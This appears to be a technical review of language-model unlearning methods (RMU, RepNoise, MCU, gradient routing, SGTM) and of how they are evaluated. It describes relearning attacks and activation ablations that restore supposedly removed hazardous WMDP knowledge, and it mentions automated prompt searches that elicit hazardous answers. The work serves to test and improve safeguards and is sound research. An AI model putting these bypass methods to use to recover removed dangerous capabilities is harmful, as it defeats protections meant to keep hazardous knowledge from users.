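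Accuracy on unlearned facts can also rise because retraining repairs general damage to the model. In one case in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, unlearning had damaged a model so badly that its general accuracy was 26.3%. A relearning attack raised its accuracy on the target material by 16.5 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 54.5%, so the model had partly regained its ability to answer questions of any kind. Deeb and Roger's 5% limit on general losses largely protects their main result from this problem.

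### How RMU changes internal activity

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU and the WMDP questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They had in mind a company that keeps its model's parameters private and applies unlearning before customers use the model. An early version of RMU, called CUT, pushed the model's activity on hazardous text away from an expert's and toward a novice's. It estimated this direction by comparing the model's activity on prompts such as "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a given topic.

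RMU replaces the novice direction with a random one. Its loss has two parts:

*L* = ‖*h*(target text) − *c***u**‖² + *α*‖*h*(general text) − *h*₀(general text)‖²

Here *h* is the activity at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is the original model's activity at the same layer, **u** is a random vector of length 1, fixed throughout training, and *c* is a large number. The first term pushes the activity on all target text toward the same meaningless point. The second term keeps the activity on general text where it was, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms.

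CUT looked successful in its first tests. It lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 65.5% to 29.3% and its MMLU score by 1.5 points. Linear probes did only slightly better than chance. On a larger model, an automated search for prompts that would elicit a hazardous answer failed after 2,500 steps, although it had needed fewer than 50 before unlearning. That search covered only one question from each of the two fields.

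*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note, compares a released RMU model with its original. On hazardous questions, the two models' activity was similar up to layer 8, where the RMU model's activity suddenly became much larger, and the RMU model wrote gibberish. The researchers estimated the vector that RMU had added by averaging the difference between the two models' activity over a handful of hazardous prompts, separately for biology and cybersecurity. They then stopped the RMU model from adding anything to its activity along those two directions.

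The model became coherent again and regained about 71% of its lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Two fixed directions can't hold the answers to hundreds of different questions, so those answers must have come from the RMU model's own parameters. The researchers guess that the rest of the loss occurs because RMU turns neurons that used to help with hazardous questions into sources of noise, but their attempts to confirm this were inconclusive.

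A result in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also suggests that RMU works largely by adding a signal. When the researchers replaced RMU's random vector with one associated with truthfulness, the models still lost hazardous knowledge and also did better on a test of truthfulness.

RMU also leaves most of the network unchanged. The released model differs from the original only in the output weights of its MLP neurons, and Li and colleagues found that updating three layers was enough. As with edits at chosen layers, anything stored elsewhere remains. Later tests on Wikipedia biology use RMU as a comparison for relearning speed.

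### RepNoise and the limits of a failed attack

RepNoise, a method by Rosati and colleagues, is meant to make fine-tuning ineffective by adding noise to a model's internal activity on harmful material, so it is a harder case for a test that relies on fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger obtained a treated model from the method's developers, divided the dataset into parts with little overlap and fine-tuned on T. They tried many more learning rates and numbers of epochs than before. At the best settings, accuracy on V was as high as they could get by fine-tuning the original model.

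A researcher who had tried only a few settings might have concluded that the information was gone. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness when they varied the number of relearning steps in the attack. RepNoise held up much less well against 500 steps than against 40.

If the facts in V can't be guessed, one successful attack proves that the model still stored them, but a failed attack shows only that one procedure did not work. Deeb and Roger therefore define the quality of an unlearning method by the highest accuracy that any attack reaches on V. Experiments can try only some attacks, so they can underestimate how much knowledge remains. Likewise, after someone deletes a network's designated parameters, slow relearning is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone until researchers have searched widely for a faster attack.

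### Why removal is often shallow

Most unlearning methods train a model to change its outputs or its activations at certain layers. The loss does not require removing the stored knowledge, and hiding it may be easier.

At best, unlearning through outputs would make a trained model match a reference model that was never taught the material to be unlearned. Lee and colleagues did this with Korean in models of 100 million parameters, then with arithmetic in models of 300 million. In the arithmetic experiment, one model learned all four operations, while the reference learned only addition and subtraction. The first model then learned to match the reference's outputs almost exactly.

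When the researchers trained both models on multiplication and division for 500 steps, the imitator again recovered much faster at all ten learning rates. The ability was still easy to restore even though the loss was almost perfect, so a loss based only on outputs can't guarantee removal.

Lee and colleagues took models that had already been through unlearning, shrank their parameters, mixed in random noise and then trained the damaged models to imitate the undamaged ones. The more they damaged the parameters, the more slowly the models relearned the unlearned facts. We would expect this if the leftover knowledge was in the old parameters.

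These experiments don't explain why teaching one set of facts brings back another. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded the MLP activity of Llama 3.1 8B on target text and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activity varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first few directions, called the dominant components, account for most of the variation. In their explanation, the dominant components carry features that many texts share, such as topic and grammar, while the many minor components carry details of individual texts.

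Xiao and colleagues measured how much unlearning changed the activity along each component, and how much of that change a relearning attack reversed. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. The attack often reversed more than 90% of the change along those components, but much less of it along the minor ones. Because T and V share the dominant components, an attacker who restores them for T also restores them for V.

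They also derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that *n* steps of relearning reverse along component *k*:

*R*ₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−*a*σₖ²*n*)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activity along that component and *a* is a constant. If one component has 100 times the variance of another, then when the attack has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second. The derivation assumes that the parameters move only a little and that the attacker's text resembles the target text, so it gives rough estimates.

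Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activity before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor ones. They tested it with two base methods, RMU and MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking turns the outputs of MLPs away from their original directions. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, measured on V after unlearning and again after fine-tuning on T. CIR filters common directions out of the parameter updates, and SAM looks for parameters whose loss changes little when they are disturbed.

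| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 65.3% |

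The RMU row is consistent with Deeb and Roger's finding, although RMU also lowered this model's MMLU score by 12 points, so some of the recovery may be a repair of the model's general ability. MCU alone made little difference. CIR accounted for most of the reduction in accuracy after relearning, and adding MCU to it lowered accuracy by another 5.6 points. SAM did even better on the cybersecurity questions, but worse than MCU on the biology questions and on Years. V contained only about 41 cybersecurity questions, so differences of a few points may be noise.

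The evidence for the mechanism is better than the evidence for MCU as a finished method. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy after relearning was 37.6%, about the same as with no subtraction. They also compared versions with and without MCU that had nearly the same accuracy after unlearning. Accuracy recovered to 32.6% with MCU and 38.9% without it.

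Low recovery on V is nevertheless weaker evidence of removal for MCU than for the older methods, because MCU deliberately changes the directions specific to individual texts. This is close to the blind spot that Deeb and Roger describe, where the model hides each fact separately and relearning T does little to recover V even if V is still stored. By the approximate formula, changes to minor components also reverse eventually, but more slowly. Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker could not reconstruct these details from related text however long the attack ran. A second attack, which trained the model to reproduce the original's internal activity on T, raised accuracy on V only from 25.8% to 28.7%. This attack also used only T, so it can't rule out separately hidden facts. Relearning V itself, alongside a never-trained reference, would be a more direct check.

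## The first gradient-routing tests on digits and virology

Gradient routing is applied during training, unlike RMU and other post-hoc methods, so developers know from the start which parameters to delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method and tested it on small networks, the largest with 0.7 billion parameters. Later versions work considerably better, and many of their changes address weaknesses in these first experiments.

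### Masks on the backward pass

Training computes gradients by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works backward through the network. At each step it multiplies the gradient that has arrived so far by the effect of one quantity on the next. Gradient routing adds another factor, a mask weight that depends on the training data. If *v* is a quantity inside the network and *u* stands for each quantity computed directly from it, the routed gradient is

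*g*(*v*) = Σᵤ *α*ᵥᵤ · *g*(*u*) · ∂*u*/∂*v*

When every *α* is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If *α* is 0 for virology text at a given point in the network, that text can't change any parameter that affects the loss only through that point.

Cloud and colleagues put their masks on activations, the outputs of chosen neurons or layers. In simplified form, the code is short:

```
for layer, mask in zip(layers, masks):
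    a = layer(x)
    x = mask * a + (1 - mask) * stop_gradient(a)
```

The function `stop_gradient` passes a value forward but blocks its gradient in the backward pass. The two terms add up to `a`, so the mask doesn't change the network's prediction. Only the first term carries a gradient. A mask of 1 lets the layer learn as usual, and a mask of 0 stops it from learning from this example. A negative mask reverses the update, which pushes the layer toward a worse prediction.

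To remove knowledge from language models, the researchers combined these masks with a procedure called expand, route, ablate:

1. Expand: add new neurons to the MLPs in some of the layers. These hold the designated parameters.
2. Route: train the network from scratch. On target tokens, the new neurons learn normally, while the original neurons in the same layers get a mask near or below zero. On all other text, every neuron learns normally.
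3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on general data to repair the damage.

The researchers also tried using the procedure to fine-tune trained networks, but could not get it to work. This is consistent with the difficulty of localizing knowledge once an ordinary network has stored it.

### Digits in two halves of an encoding

The first experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The encoder turned each 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers, and the decoder turned those numbers back into an image. The masks let digits 0–4 train the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and digits 5–9 only through the other 16. The loss also included an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute values of the 32 numbers, and a penalty on correlation between the two halves.

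To test the split, Cloud and colleagues trained a separate decoder on each half to reconstruct all ten digits from that half's 16 numbers. This training did not affect the encoder. The second decoder serves as a probe, because it might learn to draw digits 0–4 if information about them had leaked into the second half, which is not supposed to hold it. It is a fairly powerful probe, with three layers where a linear probe has one.

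The table gives the probe's average error per pixel on the second half, over 20 runs.

| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on digits 0–4 | Error on digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing with both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Both penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Digits 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Digits 5–9 only, weaker L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Gradient routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |

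With routing and both penalties, the probe reproduced digits 5–9 well but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The low error on 5–9 is an important control because it shows the probe could extract information from this half of the encoding. In the last row, the probe failed on both groups, so its failure on 0–4 there is not evidence of a split.

The third row is a reference encoder that was never trained on digits 0–4. Surprisingly, the probe reconstructed those digits as well as the ones the encoder had seen. Handwritten digits share strokes and curves, so an encoder that learns five of them can represent the other five. The routed half therefore carries less usable information about digits 0–4 than the encoding of an ordinary network that never saw them, which is more than a claim of localization requires.

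However, much of this comes from the L1 penalty. It penalizes storing anything in the encoding, so an encoder that only has to represent digits 5–9 drops features that help only with the others. A network trained on 5–9 alone, with a penalty a third as strong, already reached an error of 0.27 on digits 0–4. The main benefit of routing was that a single network could still reconstruct all ten digits from the full encoding.

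Cloud and colleagues call their probes "certificates", which is too strong a word. The L1 penalty shrinks the values in the encoding, so traces of digits 0–4 could survive in small differences that this decoder missed but another might find.

The probe also tests only the encoding. The encoder's earlier layers still process digits 0–4, because the first half of the encoding depends on that processing, and a little fine-tuning could probably bring those digits back into the second half. The experiment did not include a relearning attack on the encoder, which would have tested this.

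With other settings, the probe usually still did worse on digits 0–4, but the difference between its pictures was less striking. The researchers repeated the design with a classifier for photographs of 100 kinds of object. Routing again localized the classes, but the classifier became significantly less accurate.

### Stories with and without trees

Cloud and colleagues next applied the expand, route, ablate method to a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on computer-written children's stories. The target data were the stories that contained "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals, about 20% of the total. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of the first five of the model's eight layers.

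The mask varied from token to token. "Tree", which appeared only in target stories, got the strongest mask, −0.75 on the original neurons. "Bird" appeared about four times as often in target stories as in the others and got a partial mask. "The" was common in both and got no mask.

The relearning attack fine-tuned each network on 64 target stories, and the measure was the lowest loss the network reached on other target stories. The comparisons included RMU and data filtering. When every target story was correctly labeled, the filtered network had never trained on any of them, and it resisted relearning best. The ablated gradient-routing network therefore did not match one that had never learned about trees. RMU produced the highest loss before the attack, but the attack reversed most of that increase. Gradient routing ended with a higher loss than RMU, but only because it had damaged the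 network more in general. After correction for that damage, the two were about equal.

When only some tree stories were labeled and every method treated the rest as general data, gradient routing beat filtering both before and after the attack. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption, the tendency of unlabeled target data to update the designated parameters once labeled data have specialized them. Later work on Spanish stories measured absorption more directly. A control network with the same extra neurons but no routing lost almost nothing when the researchers deleted them, so the effect came from routing.

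Samples of the networks' writing give more mixed evidence. When prompted to continue a story about a big oak tree, the network trained without tree stories wrote about a shiny character called Bob who goes shopping for thread. It had evidently not learned what an oak tree is. The ablated network's continuations were barely grammatical, but they included birds, squirrels and a branch. In another of its stories, the characters found a lost toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy", which is missing only the noun "tree".

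These samples look more like suppression than removal, but there are only a few, and they came from networks trained on four times as many stories as in the main experiment. Preliminary measurements are mixed. The researchers had worried that routing merely made the routed words less likely, since the negative masks train the original neurons to predict them badly. The routed networks did worse than the never-trained network on the *other* words in tree stories, which suggests a broader effect, although general damage could also produce it. On the routed words themselves, the routed networks did better than the never-trained network. Since that network had never seen the word "tree", the routed ones had probably kept some knowledge of it.

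General performance dropped substantially, and the drop grew with the amount of data the researchers routed. The ablated network made grammatical mistakes even in stories that had nothing to do with trees. When readers asked about this, the researchers agreed that the drop was large in this setting, but said that masking the gradients of parameters instead of activations would reduce it a great deal. One of them thought the idea was sound but the method not quite right yet. That researcher saw about a 40% chance that a few changes to the setup would make localization much more stable with less harm to performance, and saw no point in scaling up without such an improvement.

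### Virology in a larger model

The largest experiment trained a 20-layer model with 0.7 billion parameters on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text. The researchers added about half of the biology texts that accompany WMDP to ensure that the training data covered virology. They chose 20 tokens, including "virus", "COVID", "vaccine", "DNA" and "bacteria", and routed the gradients from those tokens to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, without labeling any documents.

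After training, the researchers deleted the 80 neurons in each of those layers and repaired the model with 32 steps of fine-tuning on general web text. They then ran a small relearning attack by training the model for 20 steps on two virology texts, and recorded its lowest loss on held-out virology texts. The table gives the loss in nats.

| Test text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and relearning | Net rise |
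|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 | 0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 | 0.171 |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 | 0.032 |

Ablation alone did not show localization. It raised the loss by 1.94 nats on general text and by only 1.69 on virology, so the deleted neurons had become important for both. Virology performance suffered more only after repair and relearning. Its loss was then 0.18 nats higher than before, which means the model's typical probability for the right token was about 17% lower, compared with 3% lower on general text.

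The second row excludes the 20 routed words from the loss calculation, to test whether the model had merely become worse at producing them. If the original neurons had learned to avoid "virus" and "vaccine" but still held everything else about virology, this exclusion should have removed most of the rise in loss. The rise only fell from 0.182 to 0.171 nats, so the effect extended beyond the routed words. This makes simple suppression of a short word list unlikely, but the remaining parameters could still store facts about viruses that the ablated model no longer used.

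A reader objected that the two kinds of retraining were unequal. The retraining on general text used varied passages, about 4,000 according to the paper, while the retraining on virology repeated the same two texts. Performance on virology might have recovered less because its retraining was much weaker. The researchers accepted the criticism and reran the test 12 times with different data, retraining on the original mixture of general text and virology. The loss on general text returned almost to its old level, while the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 nats above it. The effect was still present, at a little over half its original size.

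The experiment still lacks two controls. The first is a model never trained on virology. It might score 0.1 nats worse than the full model or 1 nat worse, and only the first result would mean that the virology knowledge was gone. The second is a model trained without routing, damaged to the same degree by deleting neurons, and then repaired in the same way. Virology makes up a small part of the repair data and uses specialized words, so it might recover more slowly than general text after any serious damage. The control in the story experiment does not rule this out, because the deletion there did almost no damage.

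The attack was also very weak by later standards. Two texts were not enough to restore the model's full performance on virology, but the test did not establish how many would be.

### How target data could still reach the remaining parameters

Even with perfect labels, the 2024 method let target data update parameters that survived ablation, most obviously the unmasked ones. In the virology model, the researchers masked only the MLPs in eight of the twenty layers, so every token, including "virus", updated the MLPs in the other twelve layers and the attention heads in all twenty.

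Target data could also get in through the masked layers. An MLP first computes the activity of its neurons, *h* = *f*(*W*₁*x*), and then multiplies it by a second matrix, the down-projection, to produce its output, *y* = *W*₂*h*. The mask acts on the gradient at *h*. It stops the gradient from reaching the rows of *W*₁ that belong to the original neurons, but the gradient for *W*₂ is

∂*L*/∂*W*₂ = (∂*L*/∂*y*) *h*ᵀ

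Backpropagation computes the gradient for the second matrix before it reaches the mask, so the original neurons' contributions to the output still change whenever the model trains on a target token. Meng and colleagues treated this matrix as the table in which a model looks up facts, which makes it a particularly bad place to allow these updates.

Masking activations also gives earlier layers misleading updates, because backpropagation misses the part of their effect on the loss that passes through the masked neurons. Masking more layers to close the first route makes this problem worse. Shilov and colleagues later ran the 2024 method on Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The resulting model finished training with roughly the same loss, on both biology and other subjects, as a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through its training. Much of the high loss on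 biology may therefore have come from the model learning less about everything.

The research agenda *Selective modularity* sets the goal that target data should never update any parameter that survives ablation. It recommends masking parameter gradients, which leaves updates to all other parameters intact and makes it practical to cover more layers. It also recommends occasionally training the network with the designated parameters switched off, so that deleting them later does less damage. Shilov and colleagues adopted both changes. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) still uses the basic expand, route, ablate procedure, applying it to models with up to 32 billion parameters.

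## Spanish in a story model and leakage counted in training tokens

Shilov and colleagues developed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a version of gradient routing that masks parameter gradients in every layer. This closes the routes through unmasked layers and down-projections that the 2024 method left open. But SGTM can only mask gradients from labeled target data, and in practice some target data will always go unlabeled. To measure how much knowledge leaks in through unlabeled data, the researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the ability to remove. The two languages are trivial to tell apart, so the researchers could hide any share of the labels.

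### What each kind of data can change

The largest story model has 64 million parameters in 12 layers. In every layer, the researchers designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. If *d* marks the designated neurons and *r* the remaining ones, the output of an MLP is

*y* = *W*₂ᵈ*h*ᵈ + *W*₂ʳ*h*ʳ + *b*

where *h* is the activity of the neurons, *W*₂ holds their outgoing weights and *b* is a constant that belongs to the remaining parameters. Ablation removes the first term. By arithmetic from the published dimensions, the designated heads and neurons contain about 1.2 million parameters, just under 2% of the model.

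SGTM sorts the training data into three classes and treats each differently.

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled target data (Spanish) | Normal | Gradients of the remaining parameters set to zero | Designated |
| Labeled general data (English) | Designated parameters set to zero | Normal | Remaining |
| Unlabeled data | Normal | Normal | All |

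On labeled Spanish, backpropagation runs through the whole network, and the training code then discards the gradients of all but the designated parameters before the update. On labeled English, the network predicts the text without its designated parameters, as it will after ablation.

The unlabeled class is for text that a classifier can't place with confidence. Even when the labels were perfect, the researchers labeled only a quarter of the English stories and left the rest unlabeled. To imitate a classifier that misses target data, they also left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled, so those stories could update every parameter in the network.

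Shilov and colleagues let all the data, including the labeled Spanish, update the embedding table throughout training, because Spanish stories contain many tokens that English ones don't. The table is a large part of the model, and it remains after ablation. It holds a vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and these models use it both to represent the tokens they read and to score the possible next tokens.

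### Calibrated losses on Spanish and English

The English stories came to 466 million tokens. Their Spanish translation, by the language model Claude 3 Haiku, came to 718 million because the tokenizer was built mainly for English and splits Spanish words into more pieces. The 64-million-parameter model trained once on both versions.

For the main comparison, the researchers calibrated every model after training. Calibration adds a number *b*ₜ to the score of each token *t*, the same number in every context, and fits these 50,257 numbers to minimize

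*L*(Spanish) + 100 · *L*(English)

It is meant to lower losses that are high only because ablation has made some tokens extremely improbable. Suppose an ablated model gives all Spanish words together a probability of one in a thousand in Spanish text and one in a million in English text, but still ranks the Spanish words sensibly among themselves. Adding 6.9 to the score of each Spanish word multiplies its odds by about a thousand. In Spanish text, their combined probability rises to about one half, which lowers the loss on those words by about 6.2 nats. In English text, it rises to about one in a thousand, which raises the loss by 0.001 nats, or 0.1 after the weighting. The fit would therefore include this adjustment, and the apparent damage to the model's Spanish would mostly disappear.

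A high calibrated loss is better evidence of removal than a high raw loss, but it still measures only outputs. Calibration can't supply anything that depends on context, such as which verb ending goes with which subject. It also can't restore such knowledge if the network still stores it but no longer uses it, so the calibrated loss can be high even when the knowledge remains.

The never-trained reference is a model trained only on English, as it would be under perfect filtering. With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, the ablated SGTM model had almost the same Spanish loss as this reference. Filtering that missed the same 1% did clearly worse, and its Spanish loss fell quickly as the researchers hid more labels. SGTM had a higher Spanish loss than filtering at every error rate above zero. It also beat the 2024 method on both languages at every rate tested.

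SGTM ended with a higher English loss than the model trained on 99%-filtered data, about equal to that model's loss 80% of the way through training. A generally weaker model will also be worse at Spanish, so the researchers compared the models throughout training, not just at the end. At any given English loss, SGTM had the higher Spanish loss.

They also varied how often the classifier mistook English for Spanish. SGTM's advantage in removing Spanish was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories. SGTM's English loss was higher than filtering's under most conditions, though the gap shrank as the classifier got worse.

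### Leakage as an equivalent number of tokens

A difference in loss is hard to interpret in nats, because going from 10 nats to 9 takes far less training than going from 3 to 2. Shilov and colleagues therefore convert an ablated model's Spanish loss into the amount of Spanish text a model would have to train on to reach that loss.

1. Train a series of ordinary models on all the English data plus increasing amounts of Spanish. Let *f*(*n*) be the Spanish loss of the model that saw *n* Spanish tokens.
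2. Train a model with SGTM while *u* Spanish tokens are unlabeled, ablate it and measure its Spanish loss, ℓ.
3. Find the *n* for which *f*(*n*) = ℓ.
4. Divide by the unlabeled tokens: leakage = *n* / *u*.

The researchers can't train an ordinary model for every possible *n*, so they interpolate between the two models whose losses are closest to ℓ. If those models saw *n*₁ and *n*₂ tokens, the estimate is

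*n* = *n*₁ + (*n*₂ − *n*₁) · (*f*(*n*₁) − ℓ) / (*f*(*n*₁) − *f*(*n*₂))

For example, if 0.5 million Spanish tokens gave a loss of 4.4 nats, 1.5 million gave 4.0, and the ablated model's loss was 4.2, then *n* would be 1 million. Loss usually falls steeply, then flattens, so a straight line between two points slightly overestimates *n*.

In the paper's own example, 20% of the Spanish was unlabeled, which is 144 million tokens. The ablated model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

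leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067

Judged by loss, the remaining parameters learned as much Spanish from about 150 unlabeled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from one token. The 965,000 tokens correspond to roughly 2,800 stories, and the unlabeled class contained more than 400,000 Spanish stories.

Filtering always has a leakage of 1. It discards the labeled Spanish and trains an ordinary model on the rest, which is all the English plus the *u* unlabeled Spanish tokens. Its loss is *f*(*u*) by construction, so *n* = *u*. Leakage can therefore be read as a comparison with filtering at the same error rate. A leakage of 0.0067 means that SGTM leaked less than 1% as much as filtering would have.

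The measure also has a natural zero, since the model at *n* = 0 is the never-trained reference. *n* measures how far the ablated model is from that reference in training tokens, a unit that helps a developer decide how much to spend on labels.

For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage was between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. The researchers repeated the experiment with models of 8, 18 and 34 million parameters, and larger models had lower leakage at every error rate.

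### Why unlabeled Spanish mostly changes the designated parameters

Unlabeled Spanish could update the whole network, so masking alone can't explain why so little of it reached the remaining parameters. Cloud and colleagues hypothesize that this happens through absorption, in which labeled data first create features in the designated parameters that are useful for a wider range of text. Those features then help predict related unlabeled text, which reduces the error on it and leaves little for the rest of the network to learn.

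The last step follows from the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score, which is *p* − 1 for the correct token and *p* for every other token, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. Backpropagation computes every other gradient in the network from these errors. Suppose the remaining parameters alone would give the correct Spanish word a probability of 0.01, and the designated parameters raise it to 0.90. The error on that word shrinks from 0.99 to 0.10, so the remaining parameters get roughly a tenth of the gradient they would have had.

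If this is right, absorption should fail when the designated parameters take no part in predicting unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues' comparisons on tree stories included such a case, DEMix, an older modular design that gives each kind of data its own MLP in every layer and uses only one of them at a time. Unlabeled tree stories went through the MLP for general data, which had to learn them without the MLP for tree stories. Deleting the MLP for tree stories raised the loss on such stories only when all of them had been labeled.

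Another of their experiments suggests that absorption can reach beyond the labeled material. They routed the gradients for a single token, "California", to one of the dimensions a 303-million-parameter model uses to pass information between layers. After training, the tokens whose output vectors aligned most closely with that dimension were variants of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and other place names they had not routed.

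The forum essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* describes the designated parameters as a path of least resistance, because once the network can look up a fact there, training does not push it to store the fact elsewhere too. The essay adds that these parameters need enough capacity to hold the knowledge. Otherwise, training pushes some of it into other parameters to keep the loss down.

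Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients. They took a model trained with perfect labels, ran held-out stories through it without masks, and computed the relative gradient norm |∇*θ*| / |*θ*| for each story, where *θ* is either the designated or the remaining parameters. This norm is the size of the gradient relative to the size of the parameters it would change.

Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the designated parameters than in the remaining ones, while English stories did the reverse. The designated parameters also responded much more strongly to Spanish than to English. This is what absorption predicts, since none of these stories had a label or a mask.

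The remaining parameters showed much weaker separation, with gradients only slightly larger for English than for Spanish. The measured leakage was tiny, even though gradient size alone would suggest that these parameters learned a fair amount from unlabeled Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. For instance, a Spanish story could push the remaining parameters toward better predictions of punctuation or plot, which are much the same in both languages.

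Dividing by the size of the parameters also makes the result look stronger. The remaining parameters outnumber the designated ones by at least 30 to 1. If individual weights are of similar size in both groups, equal relative gradient norms would mean a gradient more than five times as large in the remaining parameters. The claim that Spanish mostly updates the designated parameters is therefore true relative to their size, but may not be true in absolute terms.

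The measurement also comes from a finished model, in which the designated parameters had already specialized in Spanish. At the start of training, those parameters are no more specialized in Spanish than the rest of the network, so they can't yet absorb unlabeled Spanish. Any leakage in that period would not show up in these gradients. A better test would measure the gradients at several points in training, in a model trained on data that included unlabeled Spanish.

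Later evidence is only suggestive. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) used SGTM on Wikipedia, with biology as the target, and measured how far apart different subjects lay in the model's final-layer activity. Medicine, chemistry and earth science moved away from unrelated subjects such as history, although SGTM treated all of them alike. This shift was a quarter to a third as large as the one between biology and the unrelated subjects. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption caused it, because articles on neighboring subjects contain unlabeled biology, but they did not test this.

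The leakage result remains the best evidence for absorption. When a filtered model and an SGTM model train on the same unlabeled Spanish, with no masking applied to it, the SGTM model retains far less Spanish after ablation. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the leakage measure is reliable.

### Spanish that the loss might not show

Leakage is calculated from loss, so like every test based on outputs, it can miss knowledge that the outputs don't show. The model that Lee and colleagues trained to imitate an English-only model would have close to zero leakage for Korean, even though it relearned Korean quickly.

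SGTM's training procedure gives a specific reason to worry about this. The designated parameters are off only for labeled English, and every Spanish story, labeled or not, runs with them on. The network could therefore learn that the text is English whenever those parameters are off, and stop predicting Spanish in that state. The remaining parameters could still store some Spanish that they use only when the designated ones are on. Ablation would then produce a high Spanish loss through suppression. The ordinary models behind *f*(*n*) have no designated parameters to turn off, so equal losses would not mean equal knowledge. This is an inference from the training procedure, and the Spanish experiments neither confirm nor exclude it.

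A relearning attack could test whether the leakage of 0.0067 is right. If it is, the ablated model should relearn Spanish about as fast as the ordinary model that saw 965,000 tokens. If it relearns much faster, the remaining parameters held more knowledge of Spanish than the loss measured. Shilov and colleagues ran their fine-tuning attack on a Wikipedia model, not on this one.

The leakage figures are also calculated from raw losses. Shilov and colleagues skipped calibration here to have fewer settings to choose and to make models of different sizes easier to compare. If ablation inflates a model's loss, that loss corresponds to too few tokens, so the figures probably understate leakage. For example, suppose ordinary models have a loss of 5.0 nats after 1 million Spanish tokens and 4.0 after 10 million. If an ablated model has a loss of 5.0, but one of those nats comes from an extra drop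 in the scores of all Spanish words, its leakage is ten times the reported value.

Work on fine-tuning shows how such a drop can arise. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) studied what language models forget when they train on text that lacks much of their vocabulary. A token that never appears is never the correct answer, so every training step lowers its score slightly. Adam, the standard training algorithm, turns small gradients that keep pointing the same way into full-sized steps. Freezing the output vectors that received the smallest gradients, mostly those of rare tokens, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of the six main settings.

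Labeled English has the same effect on Spanish words in an SGTM model, and it acts on the same configuration that remains after ablation. Ordinary models trained on a little Spanish and a lot of English are affected similarly, so part of the distortion should cancel out, though how much is unknown. Publishing both curves with calibration would answer this with little extra work, since it requires no new pretraining.

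General damage to the model also biases the estimate in this direction. The ordinary models saw the same English stories as the SGTM model, which was meant to give all the models equal general ability. But SGTM learns English less efficiently, so part of its high Spanish loss may come from being a weaker model overall.

### Spanish that arrives with labels

The formula attributes all the Spanish in the ablated model to unlabeled stories. But in this experiment, labeled Spanish also updated the embedding table, which ablation leaves in place. The paper's example has 574 million labeled Spanish tokens, four times the number of unlabeled ones. Anything the model learned from them through the table counts toward *n* but not toward *u*, so the formula overstates SGTM's leakage from unlabeled data.

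When every Spanish story has a label, *u* is zero and leakage is undefined. The ablated model could still hold some Spanish through its embeddings, and a developer would most want to know about it in this case. Reporting *n* alongside the ratio would cover this. It would also help to report *n* = 0 when the ablated model's loss is higher than that of the never-trained reference, because no amount of Spanish satisfies *f*(*n*) = ℓ there.

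An embedding table left in the model could give a relearning attack a head start. It can't form Spanish sentences, but its vectors can record which Spanish words are similar to each other and to English ones. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes the opposite choice, freezing the embeddings and the output layer while hazardous knowledge moves into the removable experts. That is easy in a pretrained model, which already has a usable vector for every token, but a model trained from scratch still has to learn its Spanish vectors.

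### Why leakage fell as the models grew

Leakage fell as model size increased, which Shilov and colleagues see as encouraging for larger models. They contrast this with data-poisoning research, where the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, so filters would have to become increasingly accurate.

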